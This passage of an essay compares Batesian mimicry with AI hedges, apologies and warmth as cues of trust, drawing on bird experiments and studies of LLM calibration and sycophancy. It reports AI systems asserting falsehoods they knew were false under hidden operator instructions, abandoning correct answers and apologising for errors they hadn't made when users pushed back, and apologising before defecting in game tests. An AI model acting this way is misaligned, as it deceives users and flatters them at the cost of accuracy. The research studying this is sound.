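At 60 per cent mimics, the mimic-to-model ratio is 1.5, and at 90 per cent it is 9. If the starlings followed the threshold rule, they treated a bitter mealworm as between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as a harmless one was good. That range is wide, and its upper end depends on two birds. Still, as the rule predicts, the warning hardly weakened over a wide range of mimic proportions and then failed.

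In *Imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström (1997) offered great tits originals and imperfect mimics one at a time in random order. The fewer mimics there were, the better both kinds of prey survived, and mimics gained most when originals outnumbered them. This gradual effect is compatible with each bird having a threshold, because birds that differ in hunger or experience would stop heeding the warning at different proportions of mimics.

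The ratio seems to matter in the wild too. For *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018) made paper replicas of two tropical butterflies, one probably toxic and the other probably an edible mimic. The replicas had plasticine bodies that kept the marks of birds' pecks. The researchers put out 500 of each kind in a Costa Rican forest and 500 of each in Ecuador.

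In Costa Rica, where the two living species are about equally common, birds attacked 56 replicas of the mimic and 30 of the original. In Ecuador, where the original is much more common, they attacked 9 and 10. The Costa Rican birds could evidently tell the two apart, probably by a slight difference in the white on the wings. They had presumably learned the difference from living butterflies, since the numbers of replicas were equal. The Ecuadorian birds either couldn't tell them apart or had little reason to try.

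The two forests differ in many ways besides their butterflies, and 19 attacks are too few to rule out a modest difference between the original and the mimic in Ecuador. But birds there attacked two other kinds of replica 17 and 20 times, about twice as often as either one, which suggests that the warning protected both the original and the mimic.

Mimics can be much rarer in nature than in these experiments. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* reports 1,405 originals and 61 mimics across three groups of lookalike butterflies, or one mimic to 23 originals. On the appliance forum in the previous section, flat answers would pass that ratio once AI wrote about one answer in 70.

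### When the number of originals matters more

Brower's experiment and several later ones kept the total number of prey constant, so raising the share of mimics from 10 to 90 per cent also cut the originals from 90 to 10 in every hundred prey. The birds may have been responding to the increase in mimics or to the drop in originals.

Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, separated the two with a simulation. Their simulated predator keeps an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how good the warningly coloured prey is to eat. Each time it eats one, the estimate moves part of the way towards that prey's value, which is 0.2 for an original and 0.8 for a tasty mimic. As the predator forgets, the estimate drifts back up towards 1. The predator attacks only if the estimate is at least as high as the value of the other food around.

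Suppose other food is worth 0.8 and the estimate is also 0.8. If the predator eats an original, the estimate drops to 0.5, halfway to 0.2, and the predator ignores all such prey until it has forgotten enough to try again. If it eats a mimic, the estimate stays at 0.8 and it keeps attacking. Each bout of attacks therefore ends with one eaten original, however many mimics the predator ate first, so extra mimics don't put the originals in more danger. Extra originals end each bout sooner, which protects every animal with the warning colours.

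Honma and colleagues simulated 5,000 predators and found that the danger to originals depended more on how many originals there were than on the ratio. When they kept the total number of mimics and originals constant, as Brower had, the danger rose with the share of mimics because more mimics meant fewer originals. They also cite an experiment with birds in which edible mimics did not raise the rate of attack when the number of originals stayed the same and there was plenty of other food.

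More mimics still lower the warning's validity, as the pooled likelihood ratio implies. The simulation describes how predators use the warning. A well-fed predator loses little by avoiding prey that has become mostly safe.

With less food around, tasty mimics do harm the originals in the simulation. Kokko, Mappes and Lindström reached a similar conclusion in an earlier mathematical analysis, *Alternative prey can change model–mimic dynamics between parasitism and mutualism*. They worked out the best policy for a predator that can die of either hunger or poison. It should try the warningly coloured prey when food is scarce but leave it all alone when food is abundant, even if the mimics are quite edible.

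Experiments with birds support this, at least for imperfect mimics. In *The Effect of Alternative Prey on the Dynamics of Imperfect Batesian and Müllerian Mimicries*, Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004) found that birds eliminated imperfect mimics when other prey was scarce but spared more of them when it was plentiful.

### Higher stakes and cruder copies

A predator should also avoid less accurate mimics when attacking an original by mistake hurts more. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested this with 30 people as the predators. Each person saw 30 patterns of blue and yellow pixels, one at a time, and chose whether to attack each one. Originals were about half blue, while mimics ranged from mostly yellow to mostly blue. Attacking a mimic earned a point. Attacking an original lost them a point and set off a wristband, which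 gave some people a mild electric shock and others only a vibration.

Participants avoided 93 per cent of the originals, with no significant difference between the two groups. But people threatened with a shock spared mimics that were about 6 percentage points further from half blue than those spared by people threatened with a vibration. They also took longer to attack patterns that resembled an original. Every spared mimic was a missed point, so people gave up part of their score to avoid the shock.

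Evidence from birds is weaker on this point. In the 1997 great tit experiment, originals survived better when they were more distasteful. Pike and Burman note that the mimics seemed to benefit too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

A predator that spares a crude copy may be unwilling to take a risk, or it may not see the difference. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, found that great tits can see very small differences. The researchers scanned real wasps and flies, blended the scans and printed the results as full-colour plastic insects, which they fixed to the lids of small dishes in a wood near Cambridge. Dishes marked with a fly contained a mealworm, and those marked with a wasp were empty.

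After three weeks of training, the wild birds mostly opened fly dishes first. The researchers then added blends that were 25, 50 or 75 per cent wasp, all with a mealworm inside. Within about ten days, the birds were opening even the 75 per cent blends significantly earlier than the true wasps. To a human eye, the best of these blends looked more like the wasp than any living hoverfly does.

The birds risked only wasted effort when they opened an empty dish. A real wasp can sting, so a bird that can see the difference may still leave a hoverfly alone. The birds also became less selective in a second experiment with many more wasp-like shapes. Taylor and colleagues suggest that telling the shapes apart may have become too much trouble.

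Other predators were easier to fool. Praying mantises and crab spiders treated a half-wasp copy much like a wasp, while jumping spiders did so only when the copy was 75 per cent wasp. In a separate test, young chickens responded most to colour, then to size, and less to shape and pattern. A mimic can therefore have large errors in features that its receiver hardly uses and still fool it.

These experiments suggest that whether mimics dilute a cue depends on the receiver's abilities, practice and motivation, as well as on how good the copy is. People who read a lot of AI text might likewise learn to spot differences that casual readers miss, if they find out when they guessed wrong.

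### Tasting when looking stops working

A predator that can't rely on colour can take a cautious bite. Uncertainty about a single mealworm is greatest when half are mimics. One measure of this uncertainty, the share of mimics multiplied by the share of originals, is 0.25 when half are mimics, 0.24 at 40 or 60 per cent, and 0.16 at 20 or 80 per cent. If birds taste prey because they are uncertain, they should taste and reject it most often when about half the mealworms are mimics.

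*Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 4,800 mealworms in 12 parks, six in Nanning in southern China and six in Kyoto. The researchers injected the originals with bitter quinine and the mimics with water, and put both on squares of the same colour. They counted a mealworm as tasted and rejected if a bird had clearly attacked it but left part of it. In both cities, these rejections peaked when 40 or 60 per cent of the prey were mimics.

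That peak alone doesn't show that uncertainty made the birds taste more. When nearly all the prey is bitter, birds may attack little of it, and when nearly all is harmless, there is little to reject. Of the prey that birds attacked in Nanning, the share they rejected was highest with no mimics and fell as mimics became more common. Birds that tasted everything and spat out the bitter prey would produce the same pattern.

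In Kyoto, the share peaked in the middle, as the uncertainty account predicts. Birds there attacked almost everything, probably because the winter was colder, and often ate bitter prey even when most of the prey was bitter. The evidence that uncertainty itself prompts tasting comes mainly from Kyoto, where each proportion of mimics was tested in only one park.

He and colleagues did not record separately how many originals and mimics the birds rejected. They cite earlier experiments in which birds that had attacked prey went on to eat more of the mimics than of the originals, so birds can use taste to tell the two apart when colour no longer helps. This works because the mimics copy the colour but not the bitterness. Tasting also harms the originals, since birds peck them too, although many survive. A reader can do something similar by checking an answer instead of judging its tone, but an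 apology is much harder to check.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A warning tells the receiver to stay away, whereas a trust cue invites the receiver to rely on the sender, so the two stop working at very different proportions of mimics. Suppose a bad outcome is three times as bad as a good one is good. A predator gains from eating mimics and suffers from eating originals, so it should avoid animals with the warning until more than 75 per cent of them are mimics. A reader gains from trusting originals and suffers from trusting mimics. If every mimic is wrong, she should stop trusting the cue once more than 25 per cent of the messages with it come from mimics.

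Brower's experiment with starlings therefore gives little reason for optimism about trust cues. The warning signal stopped working when mimics made up somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent of the prey carrying it. If the same stakes were reversed, a trust cue would stop working at somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent mimics.

The result about absolute numbers might also reverse. In Honma and colleagues' simulation, a bad meal comes from an original and ends a bout of attacks, whereas a reader's bad experience comes from a mimic and may end a period of trust. If she has other sources and is slow to try again, the number of mimics she meets could matter more than the number of honest senders. This is an inference from a simulation that covers only warnings.

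A closer parallel comes from coral reefs, where cleaner wrasses eat parasites off other fish. The bluestriped fangblenny looks like a young cleaner wrasse but tears off flesh and scales. *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis* found that fangblenny attacks succeeded more often when fangblennies were rarer relative to cleaner wrasses. So the ratio seems to matter for signals that attract as well as signals that deter.

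The fangblennies also did better on reefs with more potential victims, perhaps because each victim had fewer chances to learn. Victims can be slow to learn even when they are bitten repeatedly. *Who Resembles Whom?* reports that a single victim sometimes invites another blenny, which imitates the cleaner wrasse, to approach and is bitten several times in quick succession before avoiding it. Experienced fish learn to tell the mimic from the wrasse.

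People often get much worse feedback than these animals. A starling tastes quinine within seconds, and a great tit sees at once whether a dish is empty. Someone who follows confident but wrong advice about a dishwasher may find out that afternoon, but someone who accepts a wrong date for a battle may never find out. There may be no single moment that reveals whether an apology or warmth was sincere. The birds' skill at spotting copies therefore shows what receivers can learn from quick, clear feedback, which many readers don't get.

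AI systems also differ from Batesian mimics because many of their answers are right, which makes them more like prey that is somewhat distasteful itself. In *Müllerian mimicry*, several defended species share a warning, and in the classical theory they all benefit because each helps teach predators to avoid them. Some later theories predict that a weakly defended species can still dilute the protection of a strongly defended one. In Honma and colleagues' simulation, this happened only when other food was so scarce that predators had to eat unpalatable prey or starve. An AI system can likewise support a cue, as in the forum example, if its confidence tracks its accuracy well enough.

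The last difference is speed. Animal mimics usually evolve over many generations, while the birds in these experiments adjusted within days or weeks, so predators have time to adapt to a new mixture. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people were using it to write emails, essays and job applications. Its developers can change its tone for millions of users with one update, so a reader who has slowly learned how one version sounds when it is wrong may find that the next sounds different.

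## Whether an AI system's hedges and confident wording track its accuracy

An AI system is an original for the phrase "I'm not sure" if it uses the phrase more often when it is wrong, and a mimic if it uses it equally often whether it is right or wrong. For "this is certainly so", the test is whether the system uses the phrase more often when it is right. Maynard's honest non-signals lack the doubt or knowledge behind a person's words, but a reader who only wants a correct answer can ignore that and ask how often each phrase comes with right and wrong answers.

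### How training shapes the phrases

Developers first train an AI system to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing. Its hedges therefore start out as imitations of people's hedges, which reflect how unsure those writers were. These hedges could be mildly informative, because AI systems probably make more mistakes on questions that people are unsure about. Imitation could also lead a system to sound certain about an obscure footballer's birthplace, since people who write such sentences have usually looked it up.

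Developers then train the system on human ratings. People compare replies, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the system towards replies that this program scores highly. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, cite earlier evidence that these scoring programs tend to favour high confidence. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) A rater who can't check an answer may well prefer the version that sounds sure, which would reward unhedged wording in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

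Training AI systems to follow instructions has mixed effects, though. Terranova and colleagues compared systems before and after this training. The trained versions' internal probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse at matching how often the systems were right. The confidence the systems expressed in words matched that rate better after training, partly because they had learned to state their confidence when asked.

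### How to measure the calibration of wording

To measure whether wording is calibrated, researchers estimate the probability of being right that readers infer from each phrase, then compare it with how often answers containing that phrase are right. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented answers.

| Wording | Chance of being right, as readers take it | Number of answers | Share that are right | Gap | Likelihood ratio |
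|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is certainly so" | 95% | 600 | 80% | 15 points | 1.5 |
| "I think" | 70% | 300 | 65% | 5 points | 0.69 |
| "I'm not sure" | 35% | 100 | 55% | 20 points | 0.45 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 12.5 points. Researchers call this the *expected calibration error* and would write it as 0.125. This system is overconfident when it sounds sure and underconfident when it hedges.

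The system's wording is still informative, as the likelihood ratios show, and a reader who learned the true rates could use it. Conversely, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a system can be perfectly calibrated and give no signal. If the system in the table had used one phrase for every answer, and readers took that phrase to mean 73 per cent, its calibration error would be zero, because 73 per cent of its answers are right, but its likelihood ratio would be 1.

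Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The system in the table scores 0.61, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A cue's likelihood ratio depends on discrimination, so a low calibration error alone doesn't make an AI system an original.

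Readers interpret the same phrase differently, which makes calibration harder to measure. Terranova and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each of seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that an AI system's wording seemed to express. English phrases covered an average range of about 23 points. Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most confident phrases than speakers of the other six languages did, so a system could use equivalent words in two languages and be calibrated in only one.

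### What recent tests found

Terranova and colleagues tested 23 freely downloadable AI systems on 1,000 questions in each language. On multiple-choice questions, the best-calibrated measure was the probability that the system internally assigned to the option it chose. Users don't normally see this probability, which had an average calibration error of 0.11. The error rose to 0.28 when the system had to word its confidence in the same reply. Worded hedges were less well calibrated than the internal probabilities, and the percentages that systems stated outright were the worst calibrated, with suspiciously many 25s, 50s and 75s.

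In a smaller test on open questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot, worded confidence had an error of 0.49. That is very large, although some of it comes from the vagueness of the phrases, since the calculation spreads each phrase over the whole range that readers gave it. The systems were also small by current standards, and the error fell as they got bigger, so the figure is a poor guide to how the leading commercial systems perform.

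An AI system might use a phrase with a stable meaning, even if people expect a different one. Someone who says "perhaps" when he is nearly certain can be understood by people who know him. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such stable meanings in 13 AI systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a system's internal confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and counting how many of the new replies didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge.

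Within one set of questions, the average internal confidence behind a hedge predicted the confidence behind its later uses fairly well, with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The confidence behind a hedge also tended to be higher on sets where the system got more answers right, so "perhaps" from GPT-5 means something different on an easy quiz than on a hard one.

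The averages for different hedges were close too. Most systems ranked the phrases in a similar order across sets, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can probably learn something from whether these systems hedge at all, but not much from whether they choose "probably" or "possibly".

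Liu and Cohan measured internal confidence instead of accuracy, and a system that makes the same mistake every time counts as highly confident. Their results therefore can't show how often a system hedges when it is wrong compared with when it is right. They do suggest that current systems are somewhere between mimics and originals.

### Answering or declining to answer

The clearest way for an AI system to express doubt is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with hard factual questions. Each right answer raises a system's net score, each wrong one lowers it, and declining doesn't change it.

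The leading systems differ greatly. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 per cent of the questions right, the highest share, and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22 per cent wrong. When it fails to give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one roughly 70 per cent of the time. That rate is 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score at 54, and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

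Carbon's scores imply that it gets about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong. When it answers, it is right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but the fact that Carbon has answered is much better evidence that the answer is right. The questions are hard and the systems had no access to a search engine, so both should be right more often in everyday use.

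Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that the best AI systems scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that most systems could already answer. AI systems have become much better at this within a year, at least when they are allowed not to answer.

An update can change how reliable an AI system's answers are even when its overall score hardly moves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, which is the same AI system as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, declined fewer of the benchmark's public questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was about the same. But because that margin was spread over more answers, each answer was slightly less likely to be right.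 A user who had learned how far to trust the old version would therefore trust the new one a little too much.

Confident wording can also depend on instructions that users don't see. In another test, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more likely than other recent versions to assert falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, when an operator's hidden instructions called for them. The system identified such claims as false in its written reasoning but still asserted them in its reply.

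### What readers make of the wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to judge how likely an AI system's answers were to be right. Participants saw the question, the answer and usually an explanation, but not the system's internal probability. In the first experiment, where the explanations were in the system's ordinary style, people's judgements had a discrimination score of about 0.59 to 0.60, hardly better than guessing. The internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

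In the second experiment, the researchers had the systems write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated honest hedging by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, people's trust followed accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI systems in these experiments, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are long out of date, but the finding about readers may well still hold.

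Even so, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the AI system, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the system on the same questions. Accurate hedges are most useful to people who can check the answer, which these participants couldn't do.

All these hedges were in the first person. *U-Lens* (2026) lists the perspective of a hedge among the choices that researchers have studied. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effect of perspective in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions. When an AI system began its replies with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The first-person form seems to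 work best, and it also sounds most like a person with doubts.

Other ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty information attached to different parts of an AI system's output. Marking individual words or word fragments made people agree with the system more overall, and the study suggests that such detail can increase acceptance without helping people catch errors. Marking the relations between claims didn't affect agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the uncertainty information as a substitute for checking.

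### Whether people learn what the confidence is worth

People can correct for an AI system's overconfidence if they are told the right answer every time. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw a brief animation of coloured dots in each of 50 rounds, then an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

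One group used an overconfident AI system. Its verdicts with 70 per cent confidence were more likely to be wrong than right. In the first ten rounds, people in this group judged only 55 per cent of the verdicts correctly and accepted 62 per cent of the wrong ones. In the last ten, they judged 87 per cent correctly and accepted 19 per cent of the wrong ones. By then, people with a well-calibrated system judged 86 per cent correctly, and people with an underconfident one judged 88 per cent correctly.

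Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a short equation. If c is the confidence that the system states and v is the reader's estimate that it is right, then

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the reader's baseline trust and w is how much attention she pays to changes in the stated confidence. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to how wrong her estimate was. In the fitted equation, b started at about 0.6 and w at about 0.7. A newcomer who saw a stated confidence of 70 per cent would therefore estimate about 77 per cent, which was far too high for the overconfident system.

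A fourth group had a system that was more often right when it stated low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent, but 44 per cent of them never learned that the pattern was reversed. Most of these people ended up with w close to zero, meaning that they ignored the confidence score rather than continuing to trust high confidence. The score would have been an excellent guide if they had treated low confidence as a sign that the system was right.

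These conditions were close to ideal for learning. Someone who used the scores perfectly could have judged about 97 per cent of the verdicts correctly, but a real AI system's hedges are far less informative. The scores were also percentages with a fixed meaning, whereas Liu and Cohan found that the meaning of a worded hedge varies with the kind of question. People can evidently learn how far to trust an AI system's stated confidence, but the experiment doesn't show that they learn this from worded hedges in ordinary use.

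Miscalibrated confidence is easy to miss without feedback. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people have trouble detecting when an AI system's confidence is miscalibrated, and that the miscalibration makes them worse at judging when to rely on its advice. Everyday use is probably closer to this no-feedback case, since people often rely on AI systems' answers and rarely check them systematically, as *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes.

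### Can calibration training turn the mimic into an original?

Yona and colleagues make the optimistic case, though they doubt that AI systems will soon be able to separate everything they know from everything they don't. Across published studies of factual questions, systems' internal confidence mostly has a discrimination score between 0.70 and 0.85. At those scores, a system that has to avoid errors by staying silent must also withhold many right answers. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the right answers. With a score of 0.85, the loss was about 28 per cent.

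Their alternative is to let the system give doubtful answers but hedge them, which they call *faithful uncertainty*. "I'm confident" should mean that the system would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a conflicting one. This is feasible in principle because it depends only on the system's internal state, so training doesn't first have to solve the problem of knowing what is true. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes one method, which uses rewards during training to encourage hedges that match internal confidence.

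Even imperfect hedging could undo much of the dilution in the appliance forum example. One study that Yona and colleagues cite found an average discrimination score of 0.79. Suppose a system's internal confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and a lower one for wrong answers, and the system answers flatly whenever its confidence is above the midpoint between them. It would give 72 per cent of its right answers and 28 per cent of its wrong ones flatly, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If this system wrote half of the forum's answers, the pooled ratio for flat wording would be 3.4, compared with 1.5 when the old system was flat 90 per cent of the time, whether right or wrong. The dishwasher owner, who needs a ratio above 3, could follow flat answers again.

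Wrong answers that sound sure, 28 per cent in this example, are harder to fix. A system that learned a false date from many websites will repeat it every time, so it would state the date without a hedge even if it were perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues accept this and say that only more knowledge can remove such errors. A faithful hedge is therefore a genuine sign of the system's internal uncertainty, but only partly a sign that the answer is wrong, which is what most readers care about. Similarly, the eyewitnesses who grew more confident as they rehearsed their mistakes were sincere, but their confidence was only a partial guide to whether they were right.

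Developers also have reasons other than doubt to add hedges. A company that fears a lawsuit may want a caution on every medical answer, even the correct ones. Anthropic's audit checks for something similar, "overly hedged answers" on socially or politically sensitive topics. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) observes that research on AI systems' hedging hasn't separated performed hesitancy from genuine expressions of uncertainty, so it is hard to say how common such hedges are.

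Suppose the developer of the system in the last example tries to limit liability by adding a routine caution to half of the answers that would otherwise be flat. The likelihood ratio for a hedged answer rises from 0.40 to 0.75, so a hedge loses most of its value as a warning. The ratio for flat answers stays at 2.5, because the caution removes the same share of right and wrong ones, but there are half as many of them. The developer could avoid this by wording routine cautions differently from expressions of doubt, for instance by keeping "see a doctor" for risky topics and "I'm not sure" for doubtful answers.

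Differences between AI systems are a further obstacle. A reader who knows that an answer comes from Gemini 4 Carbon can reasonably give it more weight than a similar answer from a system that guesses more often. But when a forum member pastes in an answer under his own name, nobody else knows which system or version wrote it. Readers then see a mixture of answers from different systems. One well-calibrated system makes confident wording a better sign of accuracy across that mixture, but a popular system that always sounds certain can make it unreliable.

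Calibration training could help most where readers never find out whether a system's answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond sensibly to "not sure" and "sure" without any practice, so if a system used these words as people already understand them, readers would not have to learn how to interpret it. But an uncalibrated system could use the same words, and readers would have no way to tell the difference. Someone else would have to test the systems and publish the results.

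### Whether AI hedges change how people read each other

There seems to be no direct evidence that exposure to AI hedging changes how people read each other's hedges. Steyvers and colleagues asked only about AI systems' answers. Li and Steyvers gave participants 50 rounds with one AI system but no human adviser to judge afterward.

In terms of their equation, people may keep separate values of b and w for AI systems and for other people, or they may use partly shared values for both. If the values are separate, a doctor's "I'm not sure" would keep its usual weight however many empty hedges her patient had read from AI systems. If they are partly shared, someone who had learned to ignore an AI system's confidence, as some participants did with the reversed scores, might discount the doctor's warning too.

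## What an AI system's apologies and warmth are evidence of

An AI system's hedge is fairly easy to test, because the answer it qualifies is right or wrong. Apologies and warmth normally point to feelings or intentions, which are much harder to check in an AI system. But a user who knows she is talking to one usually cares more about whether an apology means it has found and fixed a real mistake, and whether warmth means it serves her interests, even when that requires contradicting her. Researchers can measure both, so both cues can have a likelihood ratio regardless of what, if anything, the system feels.

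### Whether an apology comes with a changed answer

When a person apologises for a wrong answer, you expect a different answer to follow. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens with 14 AI systems. They asked each system 210 questions, then challenged its answers with scripted lines ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false". Another AI system classified the 32,340 replies.

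About a third of the systems' replies to a challenge contained an apology. The systems changed or softened their first answer in 41.3 per cent of these, compared with 31.9 per cent of the replies without an apology and 35 per cent of all replies. An apology is therefore weak evidence that the answer has changed, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. In one exchange, a user doubted the date a system gave for the fall of the Berlin Wall. The system agreed with the user, apologised for the error and gave the same date again.

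Apologies depended heavily on the user's tone. The systems apologised in 22.5 per cent of replies to mild challenges and 42.4 per cent of replies to strong ones. The challenges were scripted regardless of whether the answer was right, so the strong ones were no more deserved than the mild ones. About 96 per cent of first answers to the factual questions were correct, so nearly every apology for a factual error was for an error the system hadn't made.

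Which system you are using is a better guide to whether it has changed its answer than whether it apologised. Grok 4.1 kept its first answer more than 85 per cent of the time even when it apologised. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer when it apologised, but it changed most of its answers overall.

AI systems may also change an answer without correcting it. They replaced their first claim with a different one in only 1.5 per cent of all replies, and dropped it without a replacement in 15 per cent. One system had suggested painkillers for frequent migraines. When the user objected, it apologised, said it wasn't authorised to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare professional. That may be sensible caution, but it doesn't show that the suggestion was wrong.

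### Whether a retraction means there was an error

A retraction would be good evidence of an error if AI systems gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gives little reason to expect this from small systems. Pushback made the two systems it tested switch to a wrong answer 42 or 43 per cent of the time when they had been right, but led them to the right answer only 12.5 or 14 per cent of the time when they had been wrong.

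The comparison is slightly unfair, because a system that is wrong can also switch to another wrong answer. Still, pushing back is a poor way to get a better answer from these systems. At those rates, challenging every answer improves accuracy only if the system was initially right less than about a quarter of the time.

Larger systems vary a great deal. In the tests by Alnasser and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek system in 40 per cent. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 trials on eleven leading commercial systems to study sycophancy, the researchers' term for telling users what they want to hear. In each trial, they replayed a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then asked the system for its answer again. Control trials left out the pushback, because systems sometimes change their answers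 simply when asked twice.

The results depended on how the user disagreed. On 240 short moral scenarios, GPT-5 mini switched sides 38 percentage points more often than in the control trials when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 and 22 points. A system that rarely switches in response to one kind of disagreement may therefore switch more often in response to another.

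Retractions were some evidence of how settled an answer had been. Researchers asked each system about each scenario 21 times, and pushback had an effect about 40 points larger where the verdicts were divided than where all 21 agreed. But scenarios with unanimous verdicts were much more common, and they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three systems that a stated opinion moved most. When one of those systems backs down, you can't assume that it was unsure.

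Moral scenarios have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one system redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. Both might tell the user "I was wrong", but the new working is much better evidence than the admission because the user can check it. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) distinguishes explanatory apologies from rote and empathic ones, and the explanatory kind could be the most useful of the three for the same reason. Working doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, though. When Huang and Zhang inserted a derivation into the conversation, it could keep a system from abandoning a wrong answer as well as a right one.

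### Whether an apology predicts what the system does next

When people apologize, they usually imply that they will try not to repeat the mistake. An ordinary chat doesn't retrain the AI system, so an apology in one conversation can't prevent the same mistake in somebody else's. The apology could still be evidence of what the system will do next in the same conversation.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told two copies of an AI system how the previous round had supposedly gone and let each decide whether to apologise. Each copy then saw the other's decision and message and chose its next move.

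After supposedly exploiting a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73 per cent of the time if it apologised and 41 per cent if it didn't. But after both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often if it apologised (49 per cent of the time) than if it didn't (94 per cent). In one set of 30 trials in which one copy of Mistral had exploited the other, both copies apologised and then defected every time.

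GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they defected, and then nearly always cooperated. Their apologies matched their later behaviour but were almost uninformative, because a partner who knew these systems would have expected cooperation anyway.

In a second experiment, a system that apologised could also offer to take on some of its partner's penalty points. Compensation of this kind can deter insincere people from apologising, as the first section explained. In this experiment, after one player had exploited the other, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed compensation with mutual cooperation, but Claude and Mistral did not. One reason may be that the points didn't affect any later payoff, so a system lost nothing by taking them on.

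These were single moves after an invented history, and each system played only against itself. The results show that the same words can have quite different likelihood ratios in different systems, but they don't show how well an apology predicts a chatbot's next answer to a tax question, for example.

### How people respond to the apologies

Users seem to respond well to AI systems' apologies. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of undergraduates' continued use, while demonstrably wrong or contradictory replies predicted less continued use. The apologies may have restored trust, or the students who bothered to point out mistakes may have been the ones who were going to keep using ChatGPT anyway.

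Lim, Hong and Schneider (2025), in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, studied how 464 people reacted to corporate apologies in a crisis. The apologies had either a warm or a competent tone, and the researchers attributed them to AI, a person or no particular author. People found an apology less sincere, and felt more negatively about it, when they thought AI had written it. A warm tone reduced this effect.

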